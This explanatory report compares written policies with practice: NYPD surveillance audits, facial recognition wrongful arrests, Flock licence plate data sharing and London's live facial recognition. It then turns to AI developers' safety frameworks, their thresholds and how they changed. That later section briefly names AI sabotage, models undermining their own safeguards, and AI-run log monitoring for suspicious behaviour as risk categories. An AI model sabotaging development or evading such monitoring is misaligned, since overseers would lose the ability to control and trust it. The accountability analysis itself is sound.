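Three weeks after the NYPD's reply, the council's public safety committee approved three bills to strengthen the Act. Two passed 11–0 and the third, on what the policies must contain, passed 9–2, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Public Safety* (2025). The council then enacted all three, turning several recommendations the NYPD had rejected into legal requirements.

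*Local Law No. 54* (2025) concerns what the police must give the commissioner of investigation. A council member explained before the vote that this would include a twice-yearly list of the technologies the department had acquired or stopped using (citymeetings.nyc, *Legislation on NYPD surveillance technology oversight*, 2025). *Local Law No. 55* (2025) requires a written facial recognition policy and regular audits. The police conduct the audits themselves but must share the findings with the Department of Investigation and publish them. The third law, Local Law 56, requires separate policies and named data recipients. The New York City Council (2025) announced that the package would also make the NYPD keep an internal record of the data it shares with other government agencies.

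The change in the law achieved much more than the audits had on their own. The NYPD rewrote all its policies in February 2026, and the New York City Department of Investigation reassessed its recommendations that April. Of the 15 it made in 2022, it now counted six as implemented and three as partly implemented. The NYPD had accepted two more in principle, was considering one and still rejected three, including a proposal for a working group with council members and community representatives. The NYPD had also implemented five of the seven recommendations from May 2024. It finally moved Digidog from the camera policy to one titled "Remote Controlled Robots: Tactical".

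The two recommendations that the NYPD had accepted only in principle were to keep a record of data sharing and to audit its own facial recognition searches. Both were part of the council's 2025 package, and auditors can't check conduct without them. Some delay is understandable, because building a record-keeping system takes longer than rewriting a document.

An October 2025 follow-up on the police gang database shows why auditing the same policy twice helps. The inspector general's office checked eight of its 2023 recommendations that the NYPD had accepted. The department had significantly changed how it added people to the database and removed them, and the office later counted six of the eight as implemented. But the policy still did not clearly explain what evidence officers needed before adding someone. The office made 13 new recommendations, including quarterly internal reviews, and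 the NYPD accepted them all.

### Audits in California and Washington

Auditors in California found more basic failures. In February 2020 the California State Auditor published a report on automated licence plate readers at four agencies, the police in Los Angeles and Fresno and the sheriffs of Marin and Sacramento counties. State law had required agencies to publish a usage and privacy policy for these systems since 2016. None of the four had a policy that met all the requirements, and the Los Angeles police had no plate reader policy at all. They stored about 320 million images, 99.9 percent of which showed vehicles that were not on a list of wanted cars when photographed. None of the agencies had audited users' searches to check that they had a proper purpose. California had a publication law but no annual auditor like New York's, and four years passed before this review exposed the policy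 failures.

In 2021, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether agencies knew which facial recognition systems their own staff were using. It surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen had used systems belonging to states, cities or private companies in criminal investigations, and 13 of those 14 did not track which ones their employees used. One agency first told GAO that its staff used no such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. The agency probably didn't mean to mislead anyone, but an organisation can't describe its safeguards accurately if it doesn't know which systems its staff use.

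GAO looked more closely in 2023 at seven agencies in the justice and homeland security departments. All seven had started using facial recognition services without requiring staff to take any training in the technology, and they ran about 60,000 searches while they had no such requirement. The FBI recommended training for some staff but did not require it, and only 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had completed the course.

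### Which failures the audits found

The most common problem in New York was that the NYPD's policies were vague. Few were specific enough for the inspector general to say that an officer had broken them, which protected the department from findings of misconduct. The 2025 laws made the department add detail, so future audits should find more violations even if officers' behavior doesn't change.

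Omissions were nearly as common, and the inspector general found them by comparing the policies with purchase records and manuals. This method works well for equipment, which the police have to buy, but less well for practices that involve no purchase, such as how an investigator edits a photo.

The clearest cases of police not following their written policies were the drone units that flew without specialist supervision and the California agencies that did not implement state requirements. There may well be others, because New York's inspector general lacked the records to check the K5 trial, most drone flights and the facial recognition searches. The few proven breaches are therefore a poor guide to how often officers broke the rules.

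None of the audits caught a department weakening a rule in response to being constrained by it. They weren't designed to, because an auditor who compares current policy with current practice will not notice a rule that was removed the year before.

The NYPD did not publish its ban on arming Digidog or its strict limits on StarChase, even though both would have helped its image, which suggests that carelessness explains some of the errors. The safety statements are harder to excuse. In 2022, 33 of the 36 policies stated that there were no known health and safety issues, but the NYPD admitted that it had not looked for any. It was still making the same claim about robots and GPS launchers after the inspector general objected.

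Auditors confirmed many statements as accurate or sufficient. The inspector general found the NYPD's account of how licence plate readers work "clear and comprehensive" and was satisfied with its description of the encryption and access controls. The department correctly stated that the K5 robot kept video and sound for 30 days. Its thermal camera policy was adequate for the drones and described the K5's thermal imaging properly, though it wrongly stated that the robot had no known safety issues. The department also sufficiently described what the two phone apps could do. Nearly all of these statements concern what a device does or how the department stores its data, which an auditor can check against a manual or a contract.

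One statement that the inspector general confirmed was still misleading. The NYPD wrote that its social media tools could access only information that was public or that users' privacy settings allowed officers to see. The inspector general found that officers also created fake accounts and persuaded the people they were investigating to give them access.

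## What did incidents and released records show about police practice?

New York's auditors could rarely check what officers did because they lacked the records. Elsewhere, wrongful arrests, lawsuits and public records requests have provided some of that evidence. In the United States, they show that some officers made arrests their departments' facial recognition policies prohibited, and that some departments did not know who was searching their licence plate data. London's police have published more accurate figures about one kind of facial recognition, but these omit much.

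### The rule that a match is only a lead

Many police departments let officers use a facial recognition match as a lead but require them to corroborate it with other evidence before making an arrest. The St. Louis policy, for example, calls the results "nonscientific" and forbids officers to rely on them alone for any decision.

For *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post sought police records of what officers did after a facial recognition match. Reporters identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

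These figures count a department the same whether it made one arrest without corroboration or made them every week, so they don't show what share of arrests lacked corroboration. Because practice was unclear at 17 of the 40 departments, the number that made at least one such arrest could be anywhere from 15 (38 percent), if all 17 always corroborated their matches, to 32 (80 percent), if none did.

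The St. Louis case shows how little the written rule can achieve. In 2021, detectives there were investigating an assault on a security guard at a train station. They ran a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask through the software, although its user manual calls for high-quality images. The results included Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the station. The victim, who had a brain injury, told officers he remembered very little. He first discarded Gatlin's photo and pointed to another man, but picked Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap.

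That identification was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024 after watching body-camera footage of it, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. The lead detective said in court that the method used was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

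The detectives could have argued that their witness corroborated the match, even though facial recognition software picks out people who look like the suspect and a witness shown one of them may well choose him for the same reason. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups that a match had tainted in this way. In other cases an officer compared the two photos and decided they showed the same person. A rule that requires "corroboration" without defining it allows both methods.

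Some officials think police should have that discretion. The Post found four arrests without independent corroboration in Florence, Kentucky, where the local prosecutor said police should be free to "use common sense". One of the four suspects pleaded guilty to theft, so an uncorroborated match can be correct. But a Florence detective is being sued over another arrest, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed on cheque fraud charges, which prosecutors dropped after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy treats a match only as a lead. The detective denies wrongdoing.

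The judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge reviewing a warrant request can catch a breach of the corroboration rule only if the police disclose that they used facial recognition.

Police sometimes know little about the facial recognition search behind a case. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank's investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran the search. The investigator told police in one county that the match came from facial recognition, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized". A department's rules for its own searches would not have covered this one, and detectives in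 those two counties had no clear warning that they were relying on software.

Such warnings may not help much. The ACLU of Maryland told the state's police that officers had received one in most of the known wrongful arrests.

### What changed in Detroit

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for almost two years without a policy. The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved one in 2019. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve each match, and barred arrests based on a match alone. Detroit police nevertheless wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match in February 2023.

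The policy changed again because of an earlier case. Police had arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft from a watch shop, after a shop employee picked him from six photos. The employee had seen the theft only on surveillance video. Williams first asked for an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). When he got neither, he sued. More than three years later, the city settled, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to the new rules set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

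The new rules address tainted lineups. Under the 2019 policy, a detective could argue that a lineup made the match more than the "sole basis" for an arrest. Officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup, and they need independent, reliable grounds before they hold a lineup. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead. Their report must disclose any edits to the suspect's photo and anything that makes the image less reliable, and it must accompany any warrant request.

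For four years, the settlement also bars the city from weakening the rules and requires it to show the ACLU any changes it proposes. If the department breaks the agreement, Williams's lawyers can go back to the same judge.

Detroit's police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and roughly 100 in 2023, according to figures the department gave BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. One of the nine produced a lead. In 2020, 60 percent of 115 requests produced a possible match. The department credits the stricter rules for the decline.

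A fall this large leaves far fewer chances for a wrongful arrest, but it doesn't show that officers followed the rules in the searches they did run. The department told BridgeDetroit it has no figures on how many searches led to arrests. It also says its counts include searches the state police run on its behalf. BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their numbers, was quoted $1,000 for the records, and was still waiting for a response to a narrower request when it published.

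### Who can search a department's licence plate data?

Flock Safety sells licence plate cameras to police departments, businesses and neighbourhood associations. Each customer controls its own cameras, called a "network", and can share their data with particular agencies, every agency in its state, or agencies nationwide. Many police departments describe these choices on a "transparency portal", a public web page that Flock hosts.

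Some portals disclose information that departments might have preferred to keep quiet. In *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, Adams (2025) found 27 Illinois departments with portals, 14 of which listed the agencies that could search their data. The lists contained 551 agencies outside Illinois, including an Air Force base and the US Postal Inspection Service. Illinois requires out-of-state police to promise in writing that they won't use the data to enforce abortion restrictions or immigration law, so residents and auditors could use the lists to decide where to start asking questions.

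The portals describe who has permission to search, but Flock also logs each search, including who ran it, when, for which plate, and the reason the user typed in. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights (2025), in *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, requested these logs from 48 agencies in Washington state and compared them with the agencies' sharing settings and portals. Washington law bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement.

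At least eight agencies chose to share data directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched data from at least ten other departments that had not explicitly authorised it to do so. Its agents ran thousands of searches between May and August, giving reasons such as "narcotics trafficking", "immigration" or just "investigation".

Five police departments provide the clearest comparison. Their sharing reports listed no federal or out-of-state agencies, so a reader would have expected only Washington police in the logs.

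| Department | Period of the log | Border Patrol searches? | Other immigration-related searches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Vernon | January to July 2025 | No | No |
| Olympia | January to July 2025 | No | No |
| Lynnwood | July to mid-August 2025 | No | Yes |
| Prosser | December 2024 to May 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Renton | January to August 2025 | Yes | Yes |

The list was therefore reliable in two of the five cases. The researchers could not determine why it failed in the other three. Flock may have given the Border Patrol access that the departments never approved. The departments may also have turned on a "national lookup" feature by ticking one box, without realising that this opened their data to agencies not on the list. The records did not show whether they had ticked it.

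The lists also left out organisations whose data officers could search. Renton's named 91 such organisations, but the logs show its officers searching as many as 6,511 networks at once.

A portal can also name every agency with access without showing whom the searches are for. In May 2025, someone at the Yakima County sheriff's office searched 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE", the federal immigration agency. The same month, a sheriff's office in Texas searched for a woman who had had an abortion, and its search reached cameras in Prosser. Researchers could identify these searches only because the users had typed revealing reasons, and a vague entry such as "investigation" would have made them much harder to find.

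### How Flock and the police responded

Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies* reports that police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they had not known about the Border Patrol's searches until the researchers told them. At least three departments changed their programmes that week. It is plausible that the police did not know, but not very reassuring, since Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight agencies that had shared data with the Border Patrol directly, and the logs had been available to them.

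Other departments also seem not to have reviewed their logs. Sedro-Woolley told the researchers that it had never run the reports, so "no records exist". Five more cities refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that reports their staff had not reviewed were not public records. Under that argument, a department could withhold its logs from the public by not reviewing them.

Illinois had found a similar problem two months earlier. After the Texas abortion search, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias ordered an audit of Flock that sampled 12 police agencies. Auditors discovered that US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had access to Illinois data through a pilot programme. Flock's leadership had not known about the programme, according to a statement from Giannoulias's office in Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025).

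In June 2025, chief executive Garrett Langley described data sharing as "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." In August he wrote that the company had "communicated poorly" and had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused its federal pilots and began labelling federal agencies so that customers could recognise them. It disputed Giannoulias's conclusion that it had broken the law, which carries no specific penalty. Giannoulias did not say that the border agency had been looking for immigration information, according to a wire report republished in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*.

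Giannoulias's auditors soon found that police in Forest Park, near Chicago, were also sharing plate data with the same federal agency, through a Motorola system instead of Flock's, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

Several cities, including Evanston and Oak Park in Illinois, ended their contracts with Flock, which may have put more pressure on the company than the law did. In August 2026 Flock announced further changes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. It cut the default period for keeping data to seven days and made its software for detecting misuse mandatory for every customer. Automatic detection addresses the problem of logs that nobody reads. But Flock builds and runs the detector, and according to the University of Washington researchers,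 Flock was the only major company in its market that had refused to let independent security analysts test its devices.

### London's record of live facial recognition

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses facial recognition on crowds. Officers set up cameras in a busy street, and software compares the faces of passersby with a watchlist. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. For each deployment, the Met publishes the place and date, the size of the watchlist, the estimated number of faces scanned, and the number of alerts, false alerts and arrests.

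The Met's annual report on facial recognition lists 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025, of which 10 were false. The Met divided the false alerts by the number of faces scanned, more than three million, to get a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent. As a share of alerts, which is more relevant to someone an officer has just stopped, the rate was about 0.5 percent. Both rates are low, and readers can calculate either one because the Met publishes the underlying counts.

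The choice of denominator mattered much more when the technology was less accurate. Fussey and Murray (2019), two University of Essex academics whom the Met allowed to observe its trials, examined 42 matches and could verify only eight as correct. The Met preferred to describe its error rate as about one in 1,000 faces scanned. The two figures were compatible because one was based on matches and the other on all faces scanned, but they gave very different impressions of the system's accuracy.

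Independent testing supports the later claims of accuracy at the software's recommended setting. Mansfield (2023), of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, tested the Met's software with volunteers whose identities were known. At that setting and with a watchlist of 10,000, it recognised 89 percent of the people it should have and falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000. He found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at that setting, but at looser settings the software made more false matches for Black people. Readers therefore need to know which setting the police used. The test also measured how often the software missed people it should have recognised, which deployment records can't show because a missed match produces no alert.

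Police can publish accurate figures and still use the technology unlawfully. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, which used similar cameras, because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. A table of alerts and arrests would not have revealed that problem.

### Why some descriptions were more accurate

Software that records events as they happen seems to be a better source on police practice than a rule or a list of permissions. The Met's counts come largely from the system's alerts, and Flock's logs showed searches that the sharing lists had left out. But people still supply the parts of each record that would help most in detecting misuse. An officer on the street judges whether an alert was false, and a Flock user can type almost anything as the reason for a search.

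The number of users matters too. The Met runs its own cameras, compiles its own watchlists and has officers present when the system raises an alert. A small Washington police department on Flock's network depends on the settings, habits and honesty of agencies across the country, so it can describe its own intentions accurately and still be wrong about what happens to its data. In Kimberlee Williams's case, too, a bank, an unknown searcher and three police forces each handled part of the identification.

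Detroit provides the best evidence that a court order works better than a self-published policy, but the settlement there both gave a judge power to enforce the policy and replaced a loose rule with a much more specific one. The stricter wording might have reduced searches even without the judge, particularly because each search now takes more paperwork. Indiana has since put a similar limit on matches and lineups into state law, which could help separate the two effects if anyone there counts the searches.

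### The cases nobody hears about

These incidents are not a random sample of police work. A wrongful arrest can be linked to facial recognition only if someone learns that the software was used, and police often don't mention it. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that many of the people arrested never knew about the software. When the Post published its later investigation, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure.

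Even the lists of known cases differ. The Post counted eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and Yu and Wessler later counted 14. Their list leaves out Osorio. It also leaves out Jason Vernau, whom the Post included. The software had identified Vernau correctly, but he was an ordinary customer who had used a Miami bank on the day of a fraud there.

The known cases probably overrepresent people with a strong alibi or a persistent lawyer. Gatlin's public defender first learned that police used facial recognition from his file, and then researched it herself. An innocent person who accepted a plea deal would be unlikely to appear on any list. Matches that lead to well-supported convictions are also underrepresented, because they rarely make the news. The fourteen wrongful arrests therefore show that the corroboration rule can fail badly, but not how often it fails.

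Released records are less selective because a search log includes routine searches as well as scandalous ones, but someone still decides whether to release them. Thirty-five of the 75 departments that the Post identified shared no arrest records, and they may have behaved better or worse than those that did.

Detroit has come closest to solving this problem. The 2024 settlement required its police to review every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead, and to record what independent evidence supported each one. The results would give a rate of uncorroborated arrests for the whole department. The department confirmed in spring 2026 that it had finished the audit, but it did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

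## What do AI developers' safety frameworks promise, and how much of it can be checked?

Unlike a police surveillance policy, which describes equipment that officers already use, an AI developer's safety framework mostly concerns models that don't exist yet. Its main promises are therefore that the company will take certain precautions if a model can do something dangerous. To check such a promise, an outsider has to find out whether the model can do the dangerous thing, and then whether the company took the precautions.

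Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has reached version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

California may not be able to enforce these well-known documents. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach. A company may therefore face no penalty under SB 53 for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary document.

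### Dangers and thresholds

A framework must first define the dangers it covers. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability, and only if they could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under the California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

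OpenAI tracks only dangers it can measure. It puts some others, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in a second group that it promises to study. Anthropic has a separate threshold for the risk of sabotage by an AI system, but none for hacking.

| Danger | Anthropic's thresholds | OpenAI's "High" threshold | OpenAI's "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them; separately, replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Helps novices make known weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
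| Hacking | None | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
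| Sabotage by the AI system | Has enough access and ability to make a later global catastrophe much more likely | None | None |

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and models used only inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's expert panel, which grades AI companies on safety, urged Google DeepMind to make the framework's thresholds measurable.

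### Tests, safeguards and decisions

The company then tests its models against the thresholds. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. A high score isn't decisive, because OpenAI also applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence and can order deeper studies. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or set off false alarms. It now expects a reasoned argument about risk, and says it can't specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders with access to a model could run their own tests, but they couldn't work out from either document what result would oblige the company to act.

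Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet the Critical standard. The halt is one of the strongest promises in either document, but OpenAI can lift it by writing the standard, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is high enough.

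The promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is also hard to test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the April 2025 revision sets stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the safeguards sections state no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

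For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For the first weapons threshold, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. For automated AI research, it promises to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It recommends a far more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer at that threshold should be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting the industry standard on its own.

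Executives make the final decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. The Future of Life Institute's panel found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes.

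The same people can usually change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

### What evidence would show that a company broke a promise?

Three commitments in Anthropic's policy show how much depends on the wording.

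Anthropic's promise that "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is precise enough that anyone could show a breach by finding a gap of more than six months between reports. Each report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, its precautions, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outsiders can't judge a report's quality from its publication date, but Anthropic also promises that each one will be current to within 30 days of publication and will cover every model the public can use, and outsiders can check most of that too.

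Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must also include tests "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". A report with no test results would clearly break this promise, but a report on a model that no outsider had tested probably wouldn't, because the policy doesn't define when outside testing is appropriate. To show that a lack of outside testing broke the promise, someone would need internal records, such as a memo in which staff concluded that a model needed outside testing and managers refused to pay for it. OpenAI promises to arrange outside tests of a model's capabilities only if it deems that a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible".

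Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, since a model crosses it only "if we determine" that it has. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. An outsider would need the company's confidential figures to calculate the pace. They would also have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and judge whether it was "plausible" that automation caused much of the increase.

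An outsider who concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold would still not have shown a breach. That would take evidence that Anthropic had reached the same conclusion and failed to act, or had in bad faith avoided reaching it. Leaked emails might provide that evidence, but the published policy and a published test result could not.

Precise promises can also be hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic promises to share complete, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, but only people inside the company can count the recipients.

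In other cases the public can see a developer's target but not the measurements used to judge whether it was met. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its screening software that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with several months of outsiders' findings. A goal with a date and a stated comparison is far easier to assess than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

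### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the wording of such documents on a larger scale in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 judgements.

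The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
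| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The four parts seem to count about equally towards the total, since their ceilings average 54 percent, the same as the overall ceiling. The weights matter because governance has by far the most room for improvement. A company could raise its score considerably by appointing a risk officer and involving internal auditors, without getting better at measuring what its models can do. Other industries already know how to do both. The ceiling shows that each practice is feasible for at least one company, but a single company might not find it easy to adopt them all.

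In the study, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which makes them hard to check. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

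These scores apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The researchers acknowledge that they measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. Their benchmark also came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. Someone who doubts that AI companies should copy the nuclear industry would give the totals less weight. The comparison between companies depends less on the choice of benchmark, and readers can look up and dispute any single judgement. The study dates from December 2025, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a policy that the company replaced two months later.

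### What Anthropic loosened and tightened

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

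Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, published on 24 February 2026, removed this general commitment. The framework now separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for all developers.

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
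| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full testing every six months instead of every three | A threshold for AI that can significantly speed up AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general commitment to pause | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
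| 3.2 (April 2026) | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance | Must disclose every redaction |

Since 2025, Anthropic has tightened some of its rules, mostly those on what it must publish and who reviews it, so outsiders can now learn more about its decisions. But the policy rules out fewer of those decisions, because Anthropic has also loosened rules, many of them on what it must do before it builds or releases a model.

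Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It dropped sophisticated insiders from its security standard because it thought terrorists were more likely to trick a publicly available model into helping them than to get a stolen copy, and because few employees would be capable of the theft. It stopped guaranteeing complete reports to all cleared staff because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. These explanations are reasonable, but only Anthropic is in a position to test them.

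Anthropic removed the pause commitment for a more fundamental reason. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that more than two years of experience had taught it much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The policy itself describes a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

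This argument is serious, and earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. But the argument would also have applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one.

Anthropic's policy still includes some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold back a model that could automate AI research until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make that argument for their own models, it will delay such a model to match their safety measures. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race and even one rival is careless, which may well be the most dangerous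 case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it could decide against a pause without breaking its word.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI also makes some of its promises depend on what competitors do. Under its April 2025 framework, it can adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

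The requirement to announce the change is the easiest part to check. If records showed that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards in response to a rival without announcing it, it would have broken its promise. The other conditions mostly depend on OpenAI's own assessment.

The clause is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it might only slow one. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. Under a similar clause, the first two could drop to 4 and truthfully say they were still more careful than the third. If the third then fell to 2, they could drop again. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company could argue that its small cut in safeguards added little to the danger the third had already created. Stelling and colleagues also warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

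The 2025 revision also changed which dangers the framework covered. OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and would be handled through the company's usage rules and investigations. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the group of dangers it only studies, explaining that building them takes scarce materials and that much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

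On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, it announced that it was rewriting its framework again. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. OpenAI had written in the 2025 framework that it "expect[ed]" to update the text before any model reached that threshold. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

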